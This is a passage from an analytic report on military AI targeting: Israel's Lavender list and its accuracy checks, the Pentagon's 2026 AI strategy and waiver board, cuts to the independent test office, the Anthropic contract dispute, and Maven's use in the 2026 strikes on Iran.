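The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the database was not a list of people eligible for attack.

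The IDF describes its procedure in more detail in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026). An analyst must examine the intelligence and identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under this procedure, a person's presence in the database can never be the only basis for an attack.

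Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers', because it mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did. But they directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts membership. The Post's three sources also described a score for each person, which supports the officers' account, although anonymous sources for different outlets may be the same people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

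In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* added testimony from 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. They described AI systems built to find large numbers of low-ranking Hamas members, according to the Guardian's report on the film (2026). The army rejected the testimonies (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). The film is only partly independent of the 2024 investigation, because Abraham co-directed it. Abraham and Szor write in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had published some of the soldiers' testimonies in earlier articles.

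No outsider has examined the software, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to it. The IDF confirms that Lavender exists, and the account of its scoring is well supported. The account of the sample check comes mainly from the officers Abraham interviewed, and the IDF has published no figures of its own.

### What a 90% result means

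If the 90% accuracy result applied to the whole list at its largest, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

As with the alerts from Ukraine's detection software, a list can be this inaccurate even if the software correctly classifies nearly every civilian. If Lavender scored all of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people and wrongly marked 3,700, those 3,700 were fewer than 0.2% of the people who were not members.

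The result also depends on which names the staff happened to draw. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share judged correct and n is the number of names checked. With 300 names and a result of 90%, the margin is 3.4 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86.6% to 93.4%, which means between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000. A sample of 600 would reduce the margin to 2.4 points.

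This margin covers only random sampling error and assumes that the staff judged every name correctly. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people on the list were members, and that the staff recognised all of them but wrongly confirmed half of the other 20. They would report 90% accuracy instead of the true 80%, and the list would contain 7,400 wrong names, not 3,700. Checking more names would not correct this. Such mistakes are likely if the staff relied on the same data as the software. For example, if a militant gave his phone to a cousin, the phone's history could lead both the software and the staff to misidentify the cousin as a militant.

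The result also depends on what counted as correct. According to Fortune (2024), one officer complained that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Fortune notes that the accounts could not be verified. If the staff used the same loose definition, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

Finally, the 90% is the share of names that were correct, and it does not account for others killed in the strikes. If the army bombed a correctly identified man at home and his children died with him, his name still counted as correct. The officers also said that, in the first weeks, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses every strike individually.

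### Why the figure can stop applying

An accuracy figure applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like the known militants, so the share of wrong names will usually be larger among the additions than among the names already on the list. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Threshold | People marked | Wrongly marked | Share correct |
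|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 8,800 | 76% |

If the staff had sampled names at a threshold of 80, they would have found about 90% of them correct. An officer who then lowered the threshold to 70 would have had almost twice as many targets, but four in ten of the added names would have been wrong. One of Abraham's sources said the number of people marked kept changing with the threshold. It is not publicly known whether the staff sampled at the threshold that produced the 37,000 names.

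The figure can also become outdated even if the software stays the same. The war forced most people in Gaza to leave their homes, often several times, and many lost or shared phones. Changing address and phone number reportedly raised a person's score, so displaced civilians may have begun to receive scores closer to those of militants. Engineers may have corrected for this, but the IDF has not said so.

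Militants could also reduce the list's accuracy by hiding, since people listed by mistake are less likely to know they have a reason to hide. Suppose a list contains 900 militants and 100 other people, and half of the militants throw away their phones and hide in tunnels. The army can then locate 450 militants and the same 100 others, so the share of militants among the people it can find falls from 90% to about 82%.

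### Whether the check was adequate

The reported check used a respectable sample of several hundred names, while Ukraine's guidance trial gave each company only three attempts. It also used real names from the list, whereas a test on a range can leave out the hardest battlefield conditions. The check was good enough for deciding whether Lavender could suggest people for analysts to investigate.

The check was too weak to justify adopting the list with almost no further investigation. A strong enough check would have required staff to judge the names from independent evidence, without seeing the scores, and to include enough names just above the threshold, where mistakes are most common. Staff would also have had to repeat it whenever the threshold changed, and regularly as people moved. No published account mentions any of these steps, and RUSI found no sign that the army corrected the model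 while using it. It is also unclear whether anyone chose a pass mark before seeing the result. Without one, the army could have accepted a result of 85% as readily as 90%.

A better check would have been feasible. If each investigation took two hours, ten analysts working eight hours a day could check 300 names in seven and a half working days. The program had also existed for about three years, so staff could have prepared the method and practised it before the war.

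### Whether the error rate was lawful

The law of war sets no permitted error rate. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and this duty binds Israel as customary law. The law judges commanders on the information they had at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not necessarily a violation.

A serious argument in the army's defense is that analysts working without software also make mistakes. If they were wrong about 15% of names, a list that was wrong about 10% would be an improvement, but nobody has published a comparable figure for human analysts. An army that knows one name in ten is wrong also has a reason to check again before each attack, which it would not have if the mistakes were unexpected.

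Whether the army's use of Lavender was lawful depends on what happened after the system marked someone. If the IDF's description is accurate, the list only directed analysts to people to investigate, and even a high error rate could be lawful because the analysts would reject the wrong names. If the officers' description is accurate, most of the errors went straight into the strike process. The army would then have accepted thousands of doubtful identifications that it could feasibly have checked, which is very hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets.

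Woodcock and Rehak argue in their June 2026 paper that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law of war, as they explain in the netzpolitik.org interview. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that using them risked breaking the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets.

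David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, cautioned against blaming the technology. In The National (2024), Omand pointed out that the Israeli military had given nobody independent access and that people set the rules for attacks. Omand thought the rules were at fault if things were going wrong. This view is compatible with the officers' account, in which people chose the threshold, accepted the error rate and decided how little checking to require.

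### Whether analysts could catch the mistakes

A 20-second check that the target is male can catch only women listed by mistake. If 10% of the 3,700 wrong names in the earlier illustration belonged to women, the check would remove 370 and leave 3,330. One officer said a human added nothing except a stamp of approval, according to Common Dreams.

Analysts could have caught far more errors with time and an independent source. They could have compared a voice on the phone with an earlier recording of the suspect, or checked whether a neighbour's description fitted. In *NAZA*, an officer described hundreds of cases in which the army knew a family was going about its normal life before the officer cleared the strike. Surveillance this close could sometimes have revealed that the army had the wrong person. Abraham and Szor also report that in many cases the target was not in the house, an error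 that the 90% figure does not measure.

At 20 seconds a name, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, it takes 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. The army could have needed less time by checking only the people it was about to attack. It struck an average of about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days. Even if all of these had been people, 27 analysts working the same hours could have spent half an hour on each. These estimates leave out the time needed to gather new intelligence, but they suggest that half-hour checks would have slowed the bombing without stopping it.

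The idea of removing that delay predates the war. Abraham describes a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, proposed a machine to overcome a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The approval step also gives a person a chance to notice the machine's mistakes.

The IDF could answer much of the criticism by publishing its records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

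### Israel's review rules

Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the treaty duty to review new weapons does not bind it. No public Israeli document is known to require testing or legal review of targeting software before use. Even a country that requires such checks for weapons might not apply them to Lavender, which does not carry out attacks itself. Articles of War's *Israel – Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024) discusses the Israeli tools as "nonweaponized artificial intelligence". The United States, which used its own targeting software against Iran in 2026, has a similar gap in Directive 3000.09.

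According to the IDF, a standing procedure of its Intelligence Directorate binds all intelligence officers and covers every technological tool. For each target, an analyst must examine the case and an officer must approve it. In describing the procedure, the IDF does not mention testing a tool before its first use, having lawyers review the software or setting a maximum error rate. It says the tools cannot be the only basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are", which may explain why it says so little about accuracy. But the procedure then depends heavily on analysts having enough time to disagree with the software.

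The IDF maintains that the procedure applied in Gaza. The page describes the regulations "in force" without specifying whether the same text applied in October 2023. However, the IDF's April 2024 statement already described independent examinations by analysts as mandatory.

On the public evidence, Lavender was probably exempt from any formal review of the software, and the army did the sample check by choice. If the procedure in October 2023 required an analyst to examine each target, however, and the officers' account is accurate, the sweeping approval led to that examination being either waived or ignored. It was waived if the person who gave the approval had the authority to do so, and otherwise units ignored it. If analysts still opened every file but spent only seconds on it, they compressed the check. The order that authorised wide use of the list would help to settle this, but neither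 its text nor the name of the person who gave it is public.

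## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its board for waiving requirements

No Israeli rule is publicly known to have required a review of Lavender before the army relied on it. The Pentagon has many rules that require reviews before use, and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a board that can waive many of them for AI. The order appears in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026).

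Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force. He described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system does what its users intend. Seven "pace-setting projects" were to demonstrate the new tempo, ranging from GenAI.mil, which gives three million staff access to commercial AI models, to Agent Network, which develops AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. The chief AI office measures how fast the projects deploy, how much people use the results and what effect they have on missions. Future funding depends largely on these measures. They don't include errors, though a separate benchmark for "model objectivity" might catch some.

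### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth listed "blockers" he wanted removed, including authorizations to operate (permission to run software on military networks), "test and evaluation and certification", and rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. Officials were to weigh the risks "as if we were at war". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set up a Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. The board was to meet monthly and could escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution.

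The memo does not list the board's members. In a speech three days later, Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" within Michael's office that could take problems to the deputy secretary, Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It is not publicly known whether the board includes a tester or a lawyer.

Michael already had several roles in the review of AI. His office advises on developmental tests, and Directive 3000.09 makes him one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before development. The chief AI officer has also reported to him since August 2025, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls "an effective demotion" for that office. Giving one official this much authority can settle disputes quickly and makes him easy to hold accountable,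 but it also means that the official responsible for delivering AI fast now controls the body that can excuse it from testing.

The memo sets no time limit on the board's waivers and does not require written reasons or a report to Congress. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that it also doesn't mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that substitute for a waived requirement. For example, the board could excuse a target-recognition program from an operational test on condition that a second analyst checks its first 500 suggestions. The military would then still get some of the evidence the test would have provided.

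No waiver by the board is publicly known. The board may have granted none, or many without announcing them. It could also weaken a check without granting a waiver. A tester who expects to lose an argument before the board may settle for 30 trials instead of 300, and no record would show that the check had been reduced.

### What a statute protects

The table shows how the board's power to waive requirements, as worded in the memo, applies to the main American checks on military AI. "Probably" marks cases where a more specific Pentagon rule might limit the board.

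| Check | Where the requirement comes from | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| First operational test before a major program goes beyond a small production run | Statute | No |
| Operational assessment of equipment bought under the urgent-needs law | Statute | No |
| An independent operational test office that reports to Congress | Statute | No |
| Notice to Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Statute | No |
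| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Probably |
| Testing of smaller autonomous weapons programs | Directive 3000.09 and general test policy | Probably |
| Legal review of new weapons | Pentagon policy | Probably, though the law of war still applies |
| Test data that developers have never seen | Manual on testing AI | Yes |
| The five AI principles of 2020 | Pentagon policy | Yes |

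The statutes mostly protect testing of large, expensive programs such as ships and aircraft. AI software is often cheaper, and the Pentagon tends to buy it by faster routes, so the board can waive most of the checks that matter most for AI. GAO has asked whether Congress should explicitly require the independent test office to oversee "middle tier" and classified programs, a requirement that is not clear in current law.

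It is hardest to tell whether the board can waive senior review. Directive 3000.09 lets only the deputy secretary waive it, and a lawyer could argue that this specific rule still applies despite the board's general power. If the board can waive the review too, Congress might not find out. The law requires notice of waivers "under" the directive, and the Pentagon might say that the board had acted under the strategy instead. That reading would defeat the law's obvious purpose, but the memo does not rule it out.

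### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also ordered the chief AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest commercial models can be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The order requires only that deployment at this speed be possible, not that a model be used after failing its tests.

There is a good argument for the rule. If a company releases a new model every four months and the Pentagon takes six months to evaluate each one, every model is out of date before troops receive it. If the newer model also makes fewer mistakes, a long evaluation keeps people using the worse one.

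Whether 30 days is enough depends on the kind of test. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it takes longer to learn whether tired analysts notice when the model is wrong. Results for one task also may not carry over to another. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may do much better, but such a wide range is a reason to test each new version on each job. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI does not yet cover generative models, so testers have a month to do this without a written procedure.

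The Pentagon has not always moved as fast as Hegseth wanted. In his January speech, he said that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. It arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The delay did not break the 30-day rule, because adding a supplier is a bigger job than updating a model already in use, but it does suggest that removing requirements was not enough to make deployment fast.

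### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

Since 2020 the Pentagon had defined responsible AI by its five principles. In his speech Hegseth replaced this definition with "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. "Gone are the days of equitable AI", he said. The memo bans models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. It gives the chief AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity, and directs the office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

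Truthfulness is worth testing, and it overlaps with reliability. An intelligence model is bad if its answers are slanted to suit any political view. But the new definition has no clear counterpart to "traceable", meaning that an investigator can find out why a system erred, or to "governable", meaning that an operator can switch it off.

Dropping "equitable" could also cause a problem that has little to do with ideology. The principle required deliberate steps against unintended bias, and in targeting software a bias is often an error that affects one group. Suppose a camera model mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters overall, but 8% of men carrying farm tools. Testers will find this only if they compare error rates between groups. The memo does not forbid the comparison, but a program manager short of time has one less reason to make it.

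The memo does not explicitly repeal the 2020 principles, and the latest public version of Directive 3000.09 still repeats them. The understaffed oversight office that Oliverio described would probably have to determine what remains in force.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The memo gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

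This led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude was the first of its kind on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the chief AI office had awarded the company a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion:

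- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

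Hegseth had already announced the designation on 27 February. The label is usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. US forces were by then using Claude in the war with Iran.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Realistic trials could help settle the question of reliability, since testers can measure error rates, but the dispute was about who had the right to decide.

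Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

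Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before taking any formal step. They argued that a lawful process would have made the Pentagon consider the risks of the two uses Anthropic refused, including lethal autonomous weapons.

A supplier's ban is a poor substitute for a public rule, as Tillipman argues. It binds only those who signed the contract, the company can drop it, and a company that objects to a particular use usually gets a remedy only afterward. A private firm is also not accountable to anyone for decisions about national defense. But with the ban gone, the only limit on autonomous weapons is that their use be "lawful", and US law has few rules about them. Most of the detail is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite and which the president ordered it to update that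 June.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced within hours of the designation, allows any lawful use and sets limits by citing existing laws and the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to these "as they exist today". The full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether that wording would keep the current limits in place if the policy changed.

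The new contract terms may also make testing harder. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that companies may have to offer the military a different product from the one they sell to everyone else. Civilian users and researchers find many of a public model's faults, but their findings would apply less well to a military version with its restrictions removed.

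### The cuts to the independent test office

In May 2025, seven months before the strategy came out, Hegseth shrank the office best placed to judge whether a waiver was safe. He ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate every function that was redundant or not required by statute, and to keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and at most one senior executive. The office had employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff, a defense official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. GAO's tables add up to 89 civilian posts before the cut, and a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126. All three sources give 30 after the cut, though the office later regained some posts.

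Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found the office slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. A spokesman said they would return the office to its oversight role and show more trust in the military services. This argument has some merit, because the services run the trials themselves and a second set of officials can duplicate their work. But the Pentagon did not publish the review. According to the senator's letter, by May 2026 it had also provided neither a justification for the reorganization nor the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

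GAO's study found that the changes streamlined some processes, as intended, and also did damage:

- Land warfare lost the most civilian posts, falling from 19 to 4 and recovering only to 5.
- The loss of contractor support cut staff off from test data for about two months.
- The office lost the senior executives whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programs.
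- Staff had less secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

The office also dropped 92 programs from its oversight list, but it lost so many posts that the average load still rose from about three programs per civilian post to nearly four. Staff told GAO that the losses made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid operational tests. The cuts to their own office may have influenced their views, but they were also the people doing the work. GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed in service because of the cuts, but barely a year had passed since the cuts were made.

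Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight. Another former official told DefenseScoop that the cuts might slow programs down instead. That could happen if a program has to wait for one of the few people still able to approve its test plan.

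Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The office's statutory protection is limited, because the Pentagon is barred from abolishing it but could still remove two-thirds of its civilian posts within weeks.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and it balances speed and assurance more evenly than Hegseth's strategy does. Agencies must remove barriers to deployment and make the most advanced models available "without delay". They must also make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously. These assurance requirements restore some of what the January definition of responsible AI left out.

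| Principle of 2020 | Hegseth's definition, January 2026 | Memorandum 11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Use within the law | Commanders remain accountable for lawful use and civil liberties |
| Equitable | Rejected | No ideological bias |
| Traceable | No counterpart | No direct counterpart |
| Reliable | Truthful answers | Reliability and robustness, including outside intended conditions |
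| Governable | No counterpart | Controllability, meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it |

The memorandum also adopts the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute that no company should be able to disable a system troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on changes also helps with testing, since an unannounced update could make earlier results out of date.

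Kane and Chaudhry objected that the memorandum named no office responsible for assurance and provided no money for it. They are right about the money. The White House made the research on reliability and a planned AI test range "subject to the availability of appropriations", and a president cannot appropriate funds by memorandum. They are only partly right about responsibility. The memorandum gave the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint assurance strategy and standard test methods, but no single office is responsible for running the tests. The one-month deadline for new models, which Kane and Chaudhry mistakenly attribute to the memorandum, comes from Hegseth's strategy.

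The memorandum restricts exceptions more tightly than the January strategy, which sets no similar limits on the board's decisions to waive tests. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They may grant exceptions only for a defined period of up to one year, and the head of the agency must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days.

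### The July deadline

Each pace-setting project was due to hold its first demonstration with its intended users within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

The Pentagon had made some of its progress public. In early June it chose 25 companies for an event in Swarm Forge, the project for new ways of fighting with AI (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). In late June it announced the launch of Agent Network (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). GenAI.mil had been in use since December. But a project that starts in late June is unlikely to have much to demonstrate two weeks later, so the claim of a missed deadline is plausible for at least some of the seven projects,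 though demonstrations may have taken place in secret.

Some of the projects still seem to have been late, even though the board could waive the Pentagon's own requirements throughout those six months. This suggests that approvals were not the main thing holding the projects back. A missed date is not necessarily bad, since it may mean that somebody insisted on finishing the work.

### The case for the strategy

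Hegseth's argument begins with the harm that delay can do. The department now treats slow testing, contracting and network approval as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". As with his later counter-drone guidance, the aim is to make officials take that harm into account.

Some of the delay also comes from duplicated work, and the strategy pushes offices to accept each other's network approvals. Even GAO, which does not favor skipping tests, had found that the Pentagon's test policies needed reform.

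The last part of the argument is competition. The memo refers to a race and an "AI arms race" without mentioning China, the rival Replicator's planners had in mind. Commercial models improve every few months, so a force that takes two years to adopt one could face an opponent using models several generations newer. "Speed defines victory in the AI era", Michael said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

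How far this justifies dropping a test depends on whether the country is at war. In peacetime, a delay leads to deaths only if a war starts before the delay ends, while an undiscovered fault remains for as long as the system is in service. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system would save 400 lives a month in a major war, that tests take six months, and that the chance of such a war starting in any six months is 1%. If war came during the tests, troops would lack the system for three months on average. Skipping the tests would make a serious fault 20 percentage points more likely, and such a fault would kill 1,000 people in that war.

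| Choice | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 1% × 400 × 3 months | 12 |
| Field now and never test, with five years in service | 20% × 10% × 1,000 | 20 |
| Field now and finish testing within a year | 20% × 2% × 1,000 | 4 |

With these numbers, fielding early is the best choice if the postponed tests take place and the worst if they don't. The case for the strategy therefore depends heavily on whether the Pentagon can test systems after fielding them.

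### The critics' case, and a middle position

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 article on procurement law, argues that by listing testing among the obstacles, Hegseth turned governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". The old rules required a program manager to have a reason for skipping a test, but under the strategy a tester may have to defend keeping one before a board whose purpose is to remove barriers.

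The article adds that "any lawful use" terms shift risk management from suppliers to the government, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing the staff who would have to do it. Contracting officers must also now select models for "objectivity" without a method for measuring it. The Pentagon can therefore waive checks but is becoming less able to judge which ones are safe to waive.

This is a strong criticism of the board's design, but a weaker account of what the board has done, since no waiver is public. A cautious board might waive only duplicated paperwork. The critics would then be wrong about the outcome, but still right that the published rules did not guarantee it.

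Kane and Chaudhry take a position between the two. They consider many of the barriers long overdue for removal, but call removing them "necessary, but insufficient". On 1 May the Pentagon went from one supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in the testers, lawyers or test facilities needed to evaluate the models. They think this shortfall will eventually slow adoption, because operators who don't know how a model fails will either trust it too much or stop using it.

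If eight suppliers each release four models a year and each evaluation takes one team 30 days, the evaluations would occupy nearly three teams working every day of the year. If each model needs a separate evaluation for ten different military uses, the Pentagon would need about 26 teams. Automated tests would reduce that number considerably, but people would still have to write them, keep the questions out of the suppliers' training data and decide what score is good enough for choosing targets.

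## Maven and the bombing of Iran in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy was seven weeks old when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence on one screen and helps staff use it to plan strikes. On the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Much of the argument since has been about whether AI was to blame. There is less evidence on the separate question of whether anyone skipped a required check before using the software.

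### From a sensor image to a strike order

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations around the world, use Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven works, drawing partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor.

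1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals supply data. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and video and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A person checks the software's label.
4. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
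5. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Sensors record the result.

A person therefore confirms what the object is, chooses it as a target and orders the attack. Commanders assign the authority for each step through separate targeting procedures, not through the screen.

A fixed site such as a naval base can also appear on the screen because it is on a list of places that analysts described years earlier. Image recognition is little help in such cases, because detecting a building does not show who uses it.

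Accounts of the software's accuracy also conflict. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces the vision models, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's achievements. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish-language summary of press coverage, gives Maven's accuracy as about 60% and human analysts' as 84%. Neither source describes the test behind its claim, so the claims could refer to different models, years or kinds of object.

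### Where Claude was added

In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring the language model Claude to classified networks. Claude works in Maven through a layer of Palantir software that lets users ask questions about documents, build assistants and draft plans. According to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief at NGA said that language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns in them over time.

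Reports differ on how directly Claude is involved in choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a model that ranks points of interest influences which of them become targets. Similarly, if a model summarised a 40-page file and left out a line about a playground, an officer who made the decision from the summary alone would have no reason to ask about children.

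*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had also used the language model Grok to enable strikes on Iran. CSIS describes Claude as the model behind Maven's language features until then, so Grok probably ran in a different system.

### What anyone checked before the war

Maven changed hands several times between 2017 and 2026, and the public record of its checks is scattered among the offices that ran it.

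| Date | Event | What is known about checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon starts Project Maven with money from a fast purchasing route. | Fast routes usually require less testing before use. |
| 2022–2023 | The Pentagon splits Maven between NGA and the chief AI office. | NGA takes the vision models. The AI office takes the text functions and pays for the software licences. |
| September 2024 | NGA starts a trial scheme for accrediting vision models. | Assessors examine how a developer builds and tests a model. |
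| November 2024 | Palantir and Anthropic announce their partnership. | No test of Claude for use in Maven is public. |
| 10 February 2026 | The Pentagon's inspector general reports on NGA's use of Maven. | The report is classified. |
| 9 March 2026 | The deputy secretary orders the Maven Smart System to become a formal program. | The war is nine days old. |

The first row is based on a July 2017 remark by Colonel Drew Cukor, the project's founding chief. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, he said that "rapid acquisition authorities" would fund the work for about 36 months. He did not specify which authorities, so it is unclear what testing they required. The article also dates Maven's status as a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the budget, to November 2023. That probably refers to NGA's part, because the March 2026 order gave the same status to the Maven Smart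 System. If so, the software used to help plan the opening strikes was not yet a program of record, and the law on operational tests for major programs may not have covered it.

The best evidence of checking concerns the vision models. NGA's accreditation scheme evaluates a program's "model development and test procedures", according to NGA (2024). Evaluating procedures is useful, but a sound procedure can still produce a model that performs badly over a particular city. A later version of the scheme invites companies to a 90-day process, and those that pass may have an advantage in winning contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. This suggests that companies can win contracts without accreditation. NGA also says it is setting up a course in responsible AI for developers and users. It is not public which of Maven's models had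 been accredited, or how many of its users had been trained, when the war began.

The inspector general's evaluation could fill some of these gaps. Its aim was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). The final report, Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, came out 18 days before the war. Its one recommendation is classified and remains open. In June, Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a review of open recommendations on AI, including this one. An open recommendation shows that something needed correcting, but that could be a serious fault in the software or a missing signature on a data agreement.

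The Army also tested Maven with real users in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven in the 2023 and 2024 exercises matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. This is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but the quoted passage includes no count of wrong targets.

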